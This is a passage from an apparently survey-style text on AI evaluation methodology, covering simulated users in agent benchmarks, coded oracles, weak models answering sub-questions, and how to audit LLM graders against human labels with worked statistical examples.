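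A simulated user has a goal and some private facts, and it can get either wrong. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, tested models as customer-service agents for a bank, with GPT-5.2 as the customer. To check the simulated customer, they sampled two conversations from each of 97 tasks, and two annotators with customer-service experience labelled each of its messages. Only 4 of the 194 conversations had a critical error, meaning one that could make even a correct agent fail, such as made-up verification details or contradictory requirements.

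This 2% rate is per conversation, so it includes errors accumulated over many messages and is not comparable with an oracle's error rate per answer. Given the sample size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%.

Even a critical error rate of 5% would explain few of the failures, since the best agent completed only 25.5% of the tasks. The same errors would matter more for a stronger agent, and for a stricter measure such as how often an agent succeeds in all of four attempts at a task, which Shi and colleagues also report. If 2% of conversations contain a critical error at random, a perfect agent would score about 92% on that measure.

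### Simulated users that are too helpful

Checking a simulated user's messages for mistakes will not show whether it is unrealistically helpful, because all its messages can be correct. A real customer might start by asking for help with a return. A simulated one may give the name, email address, order number and date in the first message, so the agent does not have to ask for them. This extra help raises the agent's score, whereas the simulated user's mistakes usually lower it.

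*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the 165 airline and shop tasks of τ-bench. Both groups received the same instructions and dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of conversations. At that rate, a simulated test misses about two fifths of the failures that occur with people.

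The conversations differed in ways that could explain the gap. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. About half of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. People also complained more openly when the agent made a mistake, while simulators tended to try another approach.

However, the human baseline was imperfect because the participants were paid to play a role, and some may have misread the instructions, which would also lower the agent's score. A lower score does not show that a simulator is realistic either. Four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation all gave scores below the human baseline, which the researchers attribute to difficulty following the instructions.

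Participants judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check of the shop or airline database. Part of the gap between people and simulators could therefore come from the check, if it handles the two kinds of conversation differently.

Wrong replies and excessive help can also partly offset each other. Suppose an agent succeeds with 64% of people, and with 75% of simulated users who are too helpful but make no mistakes. If 5% of the simulated conversations contain a critical error, the score falls to about 71%. Correcting those errors would return it to 75%, further from the human result. An evaluator should still correct them, because the two problems will not offset each other in the same way for another agent. The corrected score estimates performance with cooperative users.

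Making a simulator more realistic is harder than correcting its mistakes. On 50 tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini a prompt based on their findings about human customers. Some of its behaviour became more like people's, but its overall similarity to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend testing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and a range of difficulty. The report should state whether the agents' ranking was the same in both tests.

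### When the gap depends on the task and the person

The gap varies with the model that plays the customer, so a single correction would not work for all simulated scores. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

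The researchers then chose 18 of the tasks for people to complete. To measure difficulty, they ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and they took three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. On the tasks that had never succeeded in simulation, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of participants in the United States. On the tasks with three successes out of five, it succeeded with 39.0%, compared with 60% in simulation.

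The result for the hardest tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because a task that succeeds 20% of the time in simulation has a 33% chance of failing all five runs. Some tasks in the 0% group were probably easier than their score suggests and would have scored higher in new simulated runs too. Selection of this kind does not explain the fall from 60% to 39%, because new runs would tend to move the 60% group up, toward the average of about 68% over all tasks. But each group had only three tasks, so either result could depend on one unusual task. Running the simulator again on the same 18 tasks would have separated the effect of selection from the effect of real users.

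The agent's success rate also differed between groups of people. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. Testing with the simulated customer produces one score for everyone, so it cannot reveal such a gap. Seshadri and colleagues found smaller differences, not statistically significant, between young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

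### Coded oracles

A program can play the oracle instead of a model when the evaluator can list everything the tested model may ask about. Huang and colleagues use coded oracles for logic, mathematics and gene regulation. In each question, the tested model asks for the value of one variable, and the program calculates a value that satisfies the rules. The answers cost almost nothing, are the same for every tested model, and are correct unless the program has a bug.

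A correct oracle can still make a test easier or harder, because several answers in these tasks may be consistent with the rules and the program needs a policy for choosing among them. An adversarial policy picks the answer that leaves the most outcomes open, and a cooperative one picks the answer that narrows them down most. Under a random policy, the oracle sometimes replies "not sure". When the researchers reran the gene-regulation tasks with four models, all four gathered enough information most often with the cooperative oracle. Performance also fell under both the random and the cooperative policies as the number of missing facts rose from one to four, so the decline does not depend on an adversarial oracle. Because the absolute scores do depend on the policy, evaluators should report it with them.

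Coded oracles are less suitable for tests of how well a model makes up its own questions. Jiang and colleagues decided against a lookup table because the 20 most frequent questions accounted for only 10.2% of the 373,060 their models asked. However, the counts they list for those 20 questions add up to 56% of the total. The smaller figure probably refers to exact wordings, and the larger one to all questions about the same property. If so, a program that recognised different wordings could have answered more than half of the questions.

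This suggests a design in which a model works out which property a question refers to and a program looks up the value. The clinical oracle in MT-InfoSeek works in a similar way, and its mismatches show that the interpretation step can still fail. Simulated users can also be partly coded. In *τ-Knowledge*, written rules fix the customer's reactions at important points, and a model writes the rest of the conversation. For example, the customer asks for express delivery only when the agent asks for a preference.

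A mixed design is also easier to audit. If the log records which property the model chose for each question, a person can check that choice without knowing anything about the hidden object. When the choice is unclear, the oracle can ask the tested model to rephrase the question, and the rephrasing doesn't count toward its question limit.

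## Weak models that answer sub-questions

A strategy that relies on a sub-question answerer can fail when the question is split, when the parts are answered, or when the answers are combined, but the score measures only whether the final answer was right. To judge the strategy itself, an evaluator needs to know how much of the lost accuracy comes from the answerer.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose the split is right with probability d, each of w answers is right with probability u, and the combining step works with probability m. If every part is needed and errors are independent,

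overall accuracy = d · u^w · m

If a question is split perfectly into five parts, a weak model answers each part correctly 95% of the time, and the answers are combined perfectly, overall accuracy is 0.95^5, or 77%. With ten parts, it is 60%.

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, use this product to work out when splitting a problem can beat attempting it directly. Each part must be easier than the whole problem, and d·m must be higher than the model's accuracy without splitting.

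Llama 3 70B did all three steps (splitting the problem, answering the parts and combining the answers) on a simple task: taking the letter at a given position in each word of a list and joining the letters together. With 90 words and only general examples in the prompt, the splits were almost always right, as were 90% of the answers to the parts and 81% of the combining steps. Yet the model solved only 11% of the problems, because each took about 26 calls and the errors accumulated. At those rates, for example, ten parts and five combining steps would all succeed 12% of the time. Someone who saw only the final score might blame the splitting, even though it was the most reliable step.

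The product can be too low because wrong answers often occur together. Suppose each of five answers is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors always fall on the same problems, 95% of problems have no error. If no problem has more than one error, 75% have none. Independent errors give 77%, which is near the bottom of that range, so correlation between errors can raise the share of problems without errors a lot but lower it only slightly. If the product is too high, the more likely cause is that the evaluator left out the combining step or measured u on easier questions than the strategy asks.

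The combining step can also repair errors. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues told the model it could fix mistakes in the partial solutions. In some cases, a badly written sub-problem left out the data and read only "Reverse the following list:". The model then treated the original problem as a single task and sometimes solved it. If the combining step repaired half of the problems that contained a wrong answer, the score would rise from 77% to 89%. But the score would then partly measure how well the combining model solves problems on its own.

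Some wrong sub-answers don't make the final answer wrong, even if they are never corrected. For example, if the question is whether two rivers are in the same country, and they are, the final answer will still be right if the answerer places both in the same wrong country.

### When one answer settles several questions

A strategy can save calls by skipping any question that earlier answers already settle. If records A and B describe the same person, and so do B and C, there is no need to ask about A and C. But if an earlier answer is wrong, the answers inferred from it can be wrong too.

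Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, calculate how far such errors spread. Suppose an answerer that is wrong on 2% of pairs compares ten records that all describe one person. The records form 45 pairs, and the correct answer for each is "same".

| Strategy | Questions asked | Wrong pairs on average | Chance that all 45 pairs are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every pair | 45 | 0.9 | 40% |
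| Compare each record with one pivot | 9 | 1.6 | 83% |
| Compare neighbours in a chain | 9 | 3.3 | 83% |

With a pivot, a wrong answer separates one record from the nine others, which makes nine pairs wrong. Nine questions with a 2% error rate therefore produce an average of 9 × 9 × 0.02 = 1.62 wrong pairs. In a chain, a wrong answer after the k-th record separates the first k records from the other 10 − k, which makes k(10 − k) pairs wrong. These products add up to 165 over the nine possible breaks, so the average is 165 × 0.02 = 3.3 wrong pairs. Both averages are slightly too high because they count a pair twice when two errors separate it, but the true values are at least 1.56 and 2.97.

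The last column of the table shows that the choice of score matters too. Skipping questions leaves more wrong pairs on average, but the whole grouping is right more often because there are fewer chances for a first error. Asking about every pair does best if the strategy also checks for contradictions. One "different" among 44 answers of "same" must be a mistake, and choosing the grouping that fits the most answers would correct it.

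The pivot and chain strategies both ask nine questions and do equally well with a perfect answerer. With a weak answerer, the chain produces twice as many wrong pairs, so comparing the two would measure how well they tolerate the answerer's errors, not how well they reason from correct answers. The difference grows with the number of records. In a simulation with 100 records and a 2% error rate, the pivot strategy wrongly separated 3.9% of pairs, and asking in random order wrongly separated 17.0%.

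Gui and Shen reach the opposite result for simple implication rules, such as "every sparrow is a bird" and "every bird is an animal". Suppose the answerer would wrongly call a stone a sparrow. If the strategy accepts that answer, it also infers that the stone is a bird and an animal, so three facts are wrong. But if it has already asked whether the stone is a bird or an animal and received a correct "no", it skips the sparrow question. In random order, the sparrow question comes first of the three a third of the time, so an average of one fact is wrong, the same as without skipping.

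Skipping therefore adds no first-order risk, which is the expected damage from single errors, ignoring the rare cases with two or more. This holds only if the order is random. A strategy that always asked about sparrows first would get all three facts wrong whenever the answerer made this mistake.

The balance also fails for rules with two conditions, such as "if whales are fish, and fish have gills, then whales have gills". If 100 such rules share the false condition that whales are fish, one wrong "yes" to it leads to errors on about nine facts on average, even when the questions are asked in random order.

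The averages for record matching and implication rules assume that each answer is wrong independently and with the same probability, but real errors can do less damage than such errors would. Gui and Shen tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on citation records, where it answered 6.6% of the pairs wrongly. They moved the errors to random pairs within each group of matching records, keeping the number of errors the same.

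| Order of questions | Wrong pairs per wrong answer, real errors | Same, errors shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot first | 1.37 | 1.73 |
| Random | 2.19 | 3.55 |
| Most similar pairs first | 0.85 | 3.48 |

Asking about the most similar pairs first worked well because the model rarely got those pairs wrong. Its error rate on the questions that settled the grouping was 2.2% in that order and 8.4% with a pivot. An evaluator should therefore measure the answerer's error rate on the questions the strategy asks.

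### Which role needs the stronger model

Cai and colleagues tested whether a search system benefits more from a stronger model for splitting questions or for answering the parts. They changed the model in one role at a time on 3,869 questions from five benchmarks, and Qwen3-32B always wrote the final answer. The table shows the average exact match across the benchmarks, where exact match is the share of final answers that match the reference exactly.

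| Model in the varied role | Splitter varied, Qwen3-1.7B answers | Answerer varied, DeepSeek-V4-Flash splits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.9% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.2% | 41.8% |

A stronger splitter raised the score by about 11 points, and a stronger answerer raised it by about 2.6. An example shows why the splitter mattered so much. The question was who the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton, was. DeepSeek split it into who his father was and who his father's mother was. When Qwen3-1.7B was the splitter, it produced a sub-question about Hugh's mother instead. The answerer named her correctly, but this didn't help identify his paternal grandmother.

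The weak answerer did well because its task was easy. It could search Wikipedia and had to base its answer on what it found. The splitter's instructions limited each question to roughly one fact about one person, place or thing, and the splitter could ask follow-up questions in up to four rounds.

The main weakness of the small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was that it rarely searched again when the first search failed. On training questions, it made a second search in 0.2% of its calls, compared with 40% for the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After training on selected examples, including ones with a useful second search, the small model scored 41.8%, the same as DeepSeek-V4-Flash in that role.

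Both comparisons cover models from Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers varied the splitter while keeping the weakest answerer, then varied the answerer while keeping the strongest splitter. They did not test the weakest splitter with the strongest answerer, so the 2.6 points may not apply to weaker splitters.

A separate experiment, in which one model filled both roles, suggests that they don't. With Qwen3-14B as the splitter, replacing the 1.7B answerer with Qwen3-14B raised the score by 4.3 points, from 32.3% to 36.6%. With DeepSeek as the splitter, the same change added only 1.5 points. The pattern was weaker with Qwen3-32B and did not hold for Qwen3-4B.

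Facts that DeepSeek learned in training may also have inflated the splitter's effect. DeepSeek answered 36.7% of these questions correctly without search, compared with 18.6% for Qwen3-32B, and a splitter that has already learned the facts can write better sub-questions. Nearly half of the splitter's 11-point gain came from the last step, replacing Qwen3-32B with DeepSeek. Without that step, the gains are 6.1 points for the splitter and 1.3 for the answerer, so the splitter still has the larger effect.

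The grading method affected the scores more than the choice of model for either role. With DeepSeek in both roles, exact match accepted 41.8% of the answers and a language-model grader accepted 61.2%. The grading method also changed the ranking of answerers. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to search for answers to whole questions scored higher than the untrained Qwen3-1.7B on exact match (41.5% to 39.2%) but lower under the language-model grader (54.6% to 57.4%).

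### When the answerer lacks the skill or the facts

An older experiment found the opposite pattern. *Divide-or-Conquer?* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested all four combinations of GPT-3.5 and the weaker Vicuna-13B on GSM8K and on DROP, a set of questions about short passages.

| Splitter | Solver | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 |
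| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13B | 28.1 | 21.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-13B | 28.5 | 20.9 |

On GSM8K, a weaker splitter lowered the score by about 2 points, and a weaker solver lowered it by 37. With Vicuna as the solver, a better splitter made almost no difference. Wu and colleagues suggest that Vicuna made too many errors to benefit from one. An evaluator who used Vicuna as the solver to compare splitting strategies would have given them all similarly low scores.

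The solver in this experiment also combined the answers, so the 37 points include errors in that step. Both models are now old, but the DROP results still show that access to the facts is not always enough, since the score fell by 34 points even though the solver was given the passage.

Splitting a question into smaller ones can make up for a model's lack of skill. In *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters often produced no readable operation when it had to write complete operations for a program to run. When the program chose the operation and its target, and the model only had to supply the rest, the model's score on one task rose from 5% to 91%. Because the program did part of the work, the 91% is not a score on the original task.

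Splitting a question cannot supply facts that the answerer doesn't know and can't look up. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models without search on 1,433 questions. They checked every split by hand to make sure that correct answers to the parts would always lead to the correct final answer.

Splitting questions into parts often helped smaller models a lot. On Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions, Qwen2.5-72B improved from 32% to 61% when it answered the parts one at a time. It could presumably recall many of the facts but not combine them in one step. The strongest models improved little or did worse. On MuSiQue, a harder set, GPT-5.1 scored 54% both when it answered directly and when it was given all the parts together, but 46% when it answered them one at a time.

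That 46% is what a perfect splitter scores when GPT-5.1 answers the sub-questions from memory. The missing 54% cannot come from bad splits, and missing facts may not account for all of it. In the one-at-a-time version, the model answered the sub-questions without seeing the original question, so some may have been ambiguous.

Madhwal and colleagues also found that when GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different answers with and without the split, both answers were wrong about 67% of the time. They attribute this to missing knowledge, but some of these cases may be dataset errors instead. In one of their examples, the question is the area of the most populous city in Punjab. With the split, GPT-5.1 chose Lahore and answered 1,772 km², but the reference answer is 310 km². Lahore is the largest city in Pakistan's Punjab province, while Ludhiana is the largest in India's Punjab state. The reference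 appears to describe Ludhiana, so the model may have correctly answered a different reading of the question.

### When the answerer sets the limit

The product formula shows which role limits the score. Suppose the splitter is right 60% of the time, each question has five parts, and the answers are always combined correctly.

| Accuracy on each part | Overall accuracy | With a perfect splitter | With a perfect answerer |
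|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 46% | 77% | 60% |
| 80% | 20% | 33% | 60% |

Improving the splitter helps more when the answerer is 95% accurate on each part, but improving the answerer helps more when it is 80% accurate. With five parts, the two improvements matter equally when u^5 = 0.6, where u is the answerer's accuracy per part, or about 90%. With only two parts, the answerer's accuracy could fall to 77% before improving it helped more than improving the splitter.

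A better splitter raises this threshold. If the answerer is right 95% of the time, a five-part strategy can be right at most 77% of the time unless the combining step repairs errors. An answerer that was adequate when the evaluator chose it can therefore become the main limit on accuracy as the tested models improve.

A weak answerer is most likely to limit the score when it has to work from memory, when its questions still require several steps of reasoning, or when the strategy needs many answers and never checks them. Search, narrow questions and a chance to ask again all reduce this effect, as they did in the experiments by Cai and colleagues. To find out whether the answerer is limiting the score in a particular test, an evaluator can replace its replies with correct ones and see how much the score rises.

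Even then, the result may depend on which answerer the splitter was built for. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) compares two splitters on tasks that require writing a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The first learned to imitate reference splits, and the second learned which splits a particular solver could handle. The first matched the reference splits two to three times as often, but the solver produced correct programs more often with the second. The ranking of strategies may therefore change with the answerer, so a fair comparison should use more than one.

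## Auditing a grader against human labels

Published error rates come from other people's questions and models, so an evaluator has to measure the grader's errors on their own test. An audit does this by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels on a sample of responses. The steps are:

1. Write down what counts as a correct response.
2. Draw random samples of both accepted and rejected responses.
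3. Have people label them without seeing the grader's verdicts.
4. Settle the cases on which the labellers disagree or are unsure.
5. Weight the labels and estimate the error rates, overall and by tested model, difficulty and answer type.
6. Repeat the audit when the grader, its prompt or the tested models change.

### Fixing what counts as correct

Without written rules, careful labellers can disagree about vague or over-long answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) compared human grades of nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions with grades from eleven language models and two text-matching rules. Under their guidelines, people had to reject an answer that was too vague, such as "December" for "December 20", and accept extra details if they were correct. People could also mark an answer "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" and send it for review.

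Three people labelled 1,200 answers under these rules and agreed with the majority label 98.5% of the time on average, so the researchers used one labeller per answer for the rest. They built the graders' prompts from the same rules. If people and the grader follow different rules, some of the grader's apparent errors only reflect differences in the instructions.

### Sampling both verdicts

Suppose a grader accepts 800 of 1,000 responses and rejects 200. People label 100 randomly chosen responses from each group and find that 4 of the 100 accepted responses are wrong and 30 of the 100 rejected ones are right. Each label from the accepted group stands for 800/100 = 8 responses, and each label from the rejected group stands for 200/100 = 2.

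| | Labelled correct | Labelled wrong | Weight | Estimated correct | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 96 | 4 | 8 | 768 | 32 |
| Rejected | 30 | 70 | 2 | 60 | 140 |
| Total | 126 | 74 | | 828 | 172 |

The weighted counts give these estimates:

- True accuracy is 828/1,000 = 82.8%.
- Sensitivity is 768/828 = 0.93.
- Specificity is 140/172 = 0.81.
- The grader's share of the recorded failures is 60/200 = 30%.

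Without the weights, the same labels would give a true accuracy of 63%, a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.95. The grader would look too strict, although it actually errs more often on wrong responses.

Labelling only one group leaves most of these numbers unknown. If people had checked only the rejected responses, they would have found that 30% of them were correct, but the true accuracy could have been anywhere from 6% to 86%. If they had checked only the accepted ones, the grader's sensitivity could have been anywhere from 0.79 to 1.

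Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises because doctors mostly give the definitive test to patients whose screening test was abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 75 of 100 patients with abnormal scans have a biopsy, but only 40 of 400 with normal scans do. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. Weighting the biopsied patients in each group to represent the whole group changes these to 57% and 91%.

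Weighting can also make an estimate depend on very few cases. Five of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had the disease. If only two had, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and if only one had, 87%. In the grading example, the specificity estimate depends similarly on the four wrong responses among the accepted ones. The true share of wrong responses in that group could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 9.8%, and that uncertainty alone allows a specificity from 0.92 down to 0.64.

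Some responses may have no verdict, and these form a third group to sample. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with research-integrity norms, one of the two graders returned no valid judgement on 979 of 21,600 responses.

### How many labels to collect

To estimate a rate q to within d either way, with 95% confidence, a simple random sample needs about

n = 1.96² · q(1 − q)/d²

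Estimating a sensitivity near 0.9 takes about 140 labelled correct responses for a margin of 5 points, and about 385 for a margin of 3 points. The labellers don't know in advance which responses are correct, so they have to label more than that. Finding 140 correct responses takes about 170 labels when the tested model's true accuracy is 82.8%, and about 470 when it is 30%.

Sampling equal numbers of accepted and rejected responses can reduce the number of labels needed. In the example, 200 labels sampled this way estimate the sensitivity to within about 2 points. A simple random sample of 200 would include only about 40 rejected responses and would estimate the sensitivity to within about 4 points.

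Specificity is harder to estimate for a strong model because the model gives few wrong responses. In the example, the margin of error for specificity is about 15 points, slightly worse than with a simple random sample. Most of this uncertainty comes from the responses the grader accepted, where each wrong response counts eight times, so extra labels are most useful there. Labelling 400 accepted responses instead of 100 would halve the margin.

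If the evaluator plans to use the error rates to correct a score, Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set first, with about ten correct and ten wrong responses. To keep the corrected score's interval short, the full calibration set should then contain wrong and correct responses in roughly this ratio, where p is the raw score:

wrong/correct = (1/p − 1) · √((1 − q0)/(1 − q1))

For the grader in the example the ratio is about 0.4, or 57 wrong responses and 143 correct ones in a set of 200.

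Comparing models takes many more labels. If the evaluator knows the grader's sensitivity for each of two models to within 5 points, the difference between the two sensitivities is uncertain by about 7 points. Reducing that uncertainty to 2 points would take about 1,730 correct responses from each model. An audit of ordinary size can therefore detect a large bias against one model, but not the small differences in sensitivity that can change the ranking of two strong models.

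### Labelling blind and settling disagreements

Human labellers may lean towards the grader's verdict if they know it, and may favour certain models if they know which one wrote a response. In *Contextual Candour* (2026), a study of how models handle sensitive information, the labellers saw neither the grader's verdicts nor the name of the method that produced each response.

Human labels can be wrong even when the labellers don't see the grader's scores. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Two people independently labelled 80 of its conversations with the automatic scores removed. They agreed on 72, but one found defects in 15 conversations and the other in only 9. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person found a real defect that the other missed.

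Even a small human error rate can distort the smallest cell of the table. If labellers wrongly reject 2% of correct responses, they will mark about 2 of the 100 accepted responses wrong by mistake, which could be half of the four marked wrong in the example. Rechecking only the labels that contradict the grader would bias the result in the grader's favour, because mistaken labels that agree with it would remain. A better method is to have two people label every sampled response, or a random part of the sample, and a third person settle disagreements without seeing the grader's verdict. The audit report should state how often the first two labellers agreed.

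### Breaking the error rates down

A single pair of error rates can hide a large bias on one kind of response. For *SciIntBench*, three people labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of wording a request, with the sample balanced across models and scientific fields. The graders agreed least with people on covert requests, but people also agreed least with each other on these, so some of the disagreement may come from unclear cases rather than grader error.

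A grader's accuracy also depends on the kind of mistake in the answer. Thakur and colleagues examined 900 answers from one weak model by hand and classified its mistakes. When GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers, it rejected 98.3% of those that named a wrong person or thing but only 33.9% of those that were too vague.

If the audit samples some groups more heavily than others, the evaluator must weight each label by the number of responses in its group divided by the number labelled in that group. A group could be "rejected answers from model A to hard problems". Small groups give wide confidence intervals, so the evaluator should choose the few most important divisions before sampling.

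### When to repeat the audit

An upgraded grader needs a new audit, because a newer or larger version is not always better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of graders from two families on four datasets. Only two of 18 upgrades produced a statistically significant improvement after correction for multiple tests. Both replaced a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters with one that had 4 billion. On one dataset, the 32-billion-parameter version was right on 76.9% of items and the smallest version on 77.9%.

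A grader also needs a new audit when the software around it changes. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the program recorded a preference for option A whenever it could not read the first verdict, and it did not log how often this happened. They therefore could not tell how much of the change in scores came from the graders. Testing a new model also requires new human labels.

### Why percentage agreement misleads

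When most answers are correct, a grader can reach high agreement with the human labels by accepting nearly everything, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected)

In the worked example, the grader agrees with people on an estimated 90.8% of responses. People call 82.8% correct and the grader accepts 80%, so they would agree by chance on 0.828 × 0.8 + 0.172 × 0.2 = 69.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.908 − 0.697) / (1 − 0.697), or 0.70.

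But kappa also depends on the share of answers that are correct. The table compares a grader with a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.81 with one that accepts every answer. In every row, Youden's J is 0.74 for the first grader and 0 for the second.

| True accuracy | Agreement, first grader | Kappa, first grader | Agreement, accepts everything | Kappa, accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
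| 50% | 87% | 0.74 | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 91% | 0.72 | 80% | 0 |
| 95% | 92% | 0.48 | 95% | 0 |
| 99% | 93% | 0.17 | 99% | 0 |

At a true accuracy of 95% or more, the useless grader has the higher agreement. Kappa shows that it is useless, but the first grader's kappa is also much lower than it was at 50% accuracy, although its error rates have not changed. Kappa can even be negative when agreement is high. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings of one quality that matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point.

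*Judging the Judges* helped draw attention to the weakness of percentage agreement. It reports that graders with more than 90% agreement with people could still give scores more than 10 points away from the human ones. These agreement figures are presumably averages over several tested models, because a grader that disagrees with people on fewer than 10% of a single set of answers cannot change the score by more than 10 points. Such averages can hide large errors on individual models. Llama 3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of answers on average, but it gave one tested model 82.75% when people gave it 56.5%.

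An early version of the paper used kappa, but the current one uses Scott's pi, which estimates chance agreement from the average of the grader's and the human labelers' acceptance rates. Kappa uses the two rates separately and takes any difference between them as given, although an audit should detect an overly lenient grader. The choice often makes little difference, and both statistics are 0.70 in the worked example.

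Correlation alone does not detect a grader that is consistently too generous. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 graders with people on 1,994 items. Thirty-six had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human scores, but only 27 of these also passed a kappa test based on how well people agreed with each other.

Collot and colleagues argue that kappa is the wrong measure when the human labels count as the truth. They recommend balanced accuracy, which ranks graders in the same order as Youden's J. In 100,000 simulated choices among three graders, the grader with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy.

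Some replacements for kappa give high scores to a grader that accepts every answer. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are heavily skewed, and uses PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. With two categories, PABAK is twice the observed agreement, minus one, so a grader that accepts everything would score 0.90 on a set with 95% correct answers. Its AC1 would be about 0.95. Sensitivity and specificity, with their intervals, describe a grader better than any of these statistics. Kappa remains useful for measuring agreement between human labellers when neither person's labels count as the truth.

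### Testing with seeded answers

Evaluators can find some of a grader's faults without a full audit by giving it seeded answers, which they already know to be right or wrong. Equivalent rewrites of the reference answer should pass, and near misses, such as a number with the wrong sign, should fail. Thakur and colleagues gave graders the reference answer itself, the words "Yes" and "Sure", and a copy of the question. Some graders rejected exact copies of the reference, and Llama 2 70B accepted many of the meaningless answers.

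Software can generate more varied seeds. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that rewrites a response to reverse its correct label, or changes its layout, wording or length while keeping its meaning. The tool edited 16 records of AI agents at work so that the agents broke the rules. Three graders each gave the expected verdict on 14 of these records, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 11. With so few seeds, Claude's true rate could be from about 44% to 86%.

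People need to check the seeds, because a faulty seed looks like a grader error. Reviewers corrected 14 of those 16 edited records before the test. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) lists three conditions for a valid seed: the test must fit what the grader is supposed to measure, the new text must contain the intended change, and the expected effect on the score must hold in that case. For example, adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage. The paper's system designs tests for each grader separately. On one task, its ranking of 11 graders had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking from human labels, compared with 0.10 for the fixed tests in *Judge Reliability Harness*.

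Seeds reveal only the kinds of error their designer thought of, and the share of seeds a grader gets wrong is not its error rate on the benchmark.

### Grading twice and using a second grader

Running the same grader several times reveals unstable verdicts, but not mistakes it repeats. When Yang and colleagues sampled Qwen3 graders repeatedly on a set of difficult comparisons, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97. By the effective-votes formula Kohli used, five such verdicts are equivalent to less than 1.1 independent ones. The smallest model was right on 46.3% of items with one vote and 48.2% with five.

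A second grader from another model family can reveal some of the first grader's repeated mistakes. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of factual recall, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. That left about 75 disagreements for people to examine, and Gemini's label was more accurate in most of them. This method requires little human review, but it misses every error the two graders share.

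Reviewing only the responses on which two graders disagree can miss most of the main grader's errors, because the second grader may make the same ones. Suppose each grader is wrong on 80 of 1,000 responses, and 50 of those errors are the same. The graders then disagree on 60 responses, and a person who reviews all 60 finds 30 of the main grader's errors but misses the 50 shared ones. In Kohli's test, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them.

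*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of medical testing methods, says that researchers usually advise against rechecking only the disagreements because this biases the estimates. Ballon and colleagues' audit of the Omni-MATH-2 graders has this limitation, since it rechecked only disagreements.

Sampling the agreements as well fixes this. In the example, people could label all 60 disagreements and 100 of the 940 agreements, giving each label from an agreement a weight of 9.4. If 5 of those 100 verdicts were wrong, the estimate would be 47 shared errors, with a range of about 20 to 105.

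Choosing items at random for human checks keeps the confidence intervals valid even when all the graders fail together. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this in simulations that made every grader misleading on the same 8% or so of items. The intervals remained valid, and the graders' quality affected only how many human labels the method needed. The method also lets an evaluator look at the results during the audit and stop early, which would make an ordinary confidence interval unreliable.

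### A release check that reported no failures

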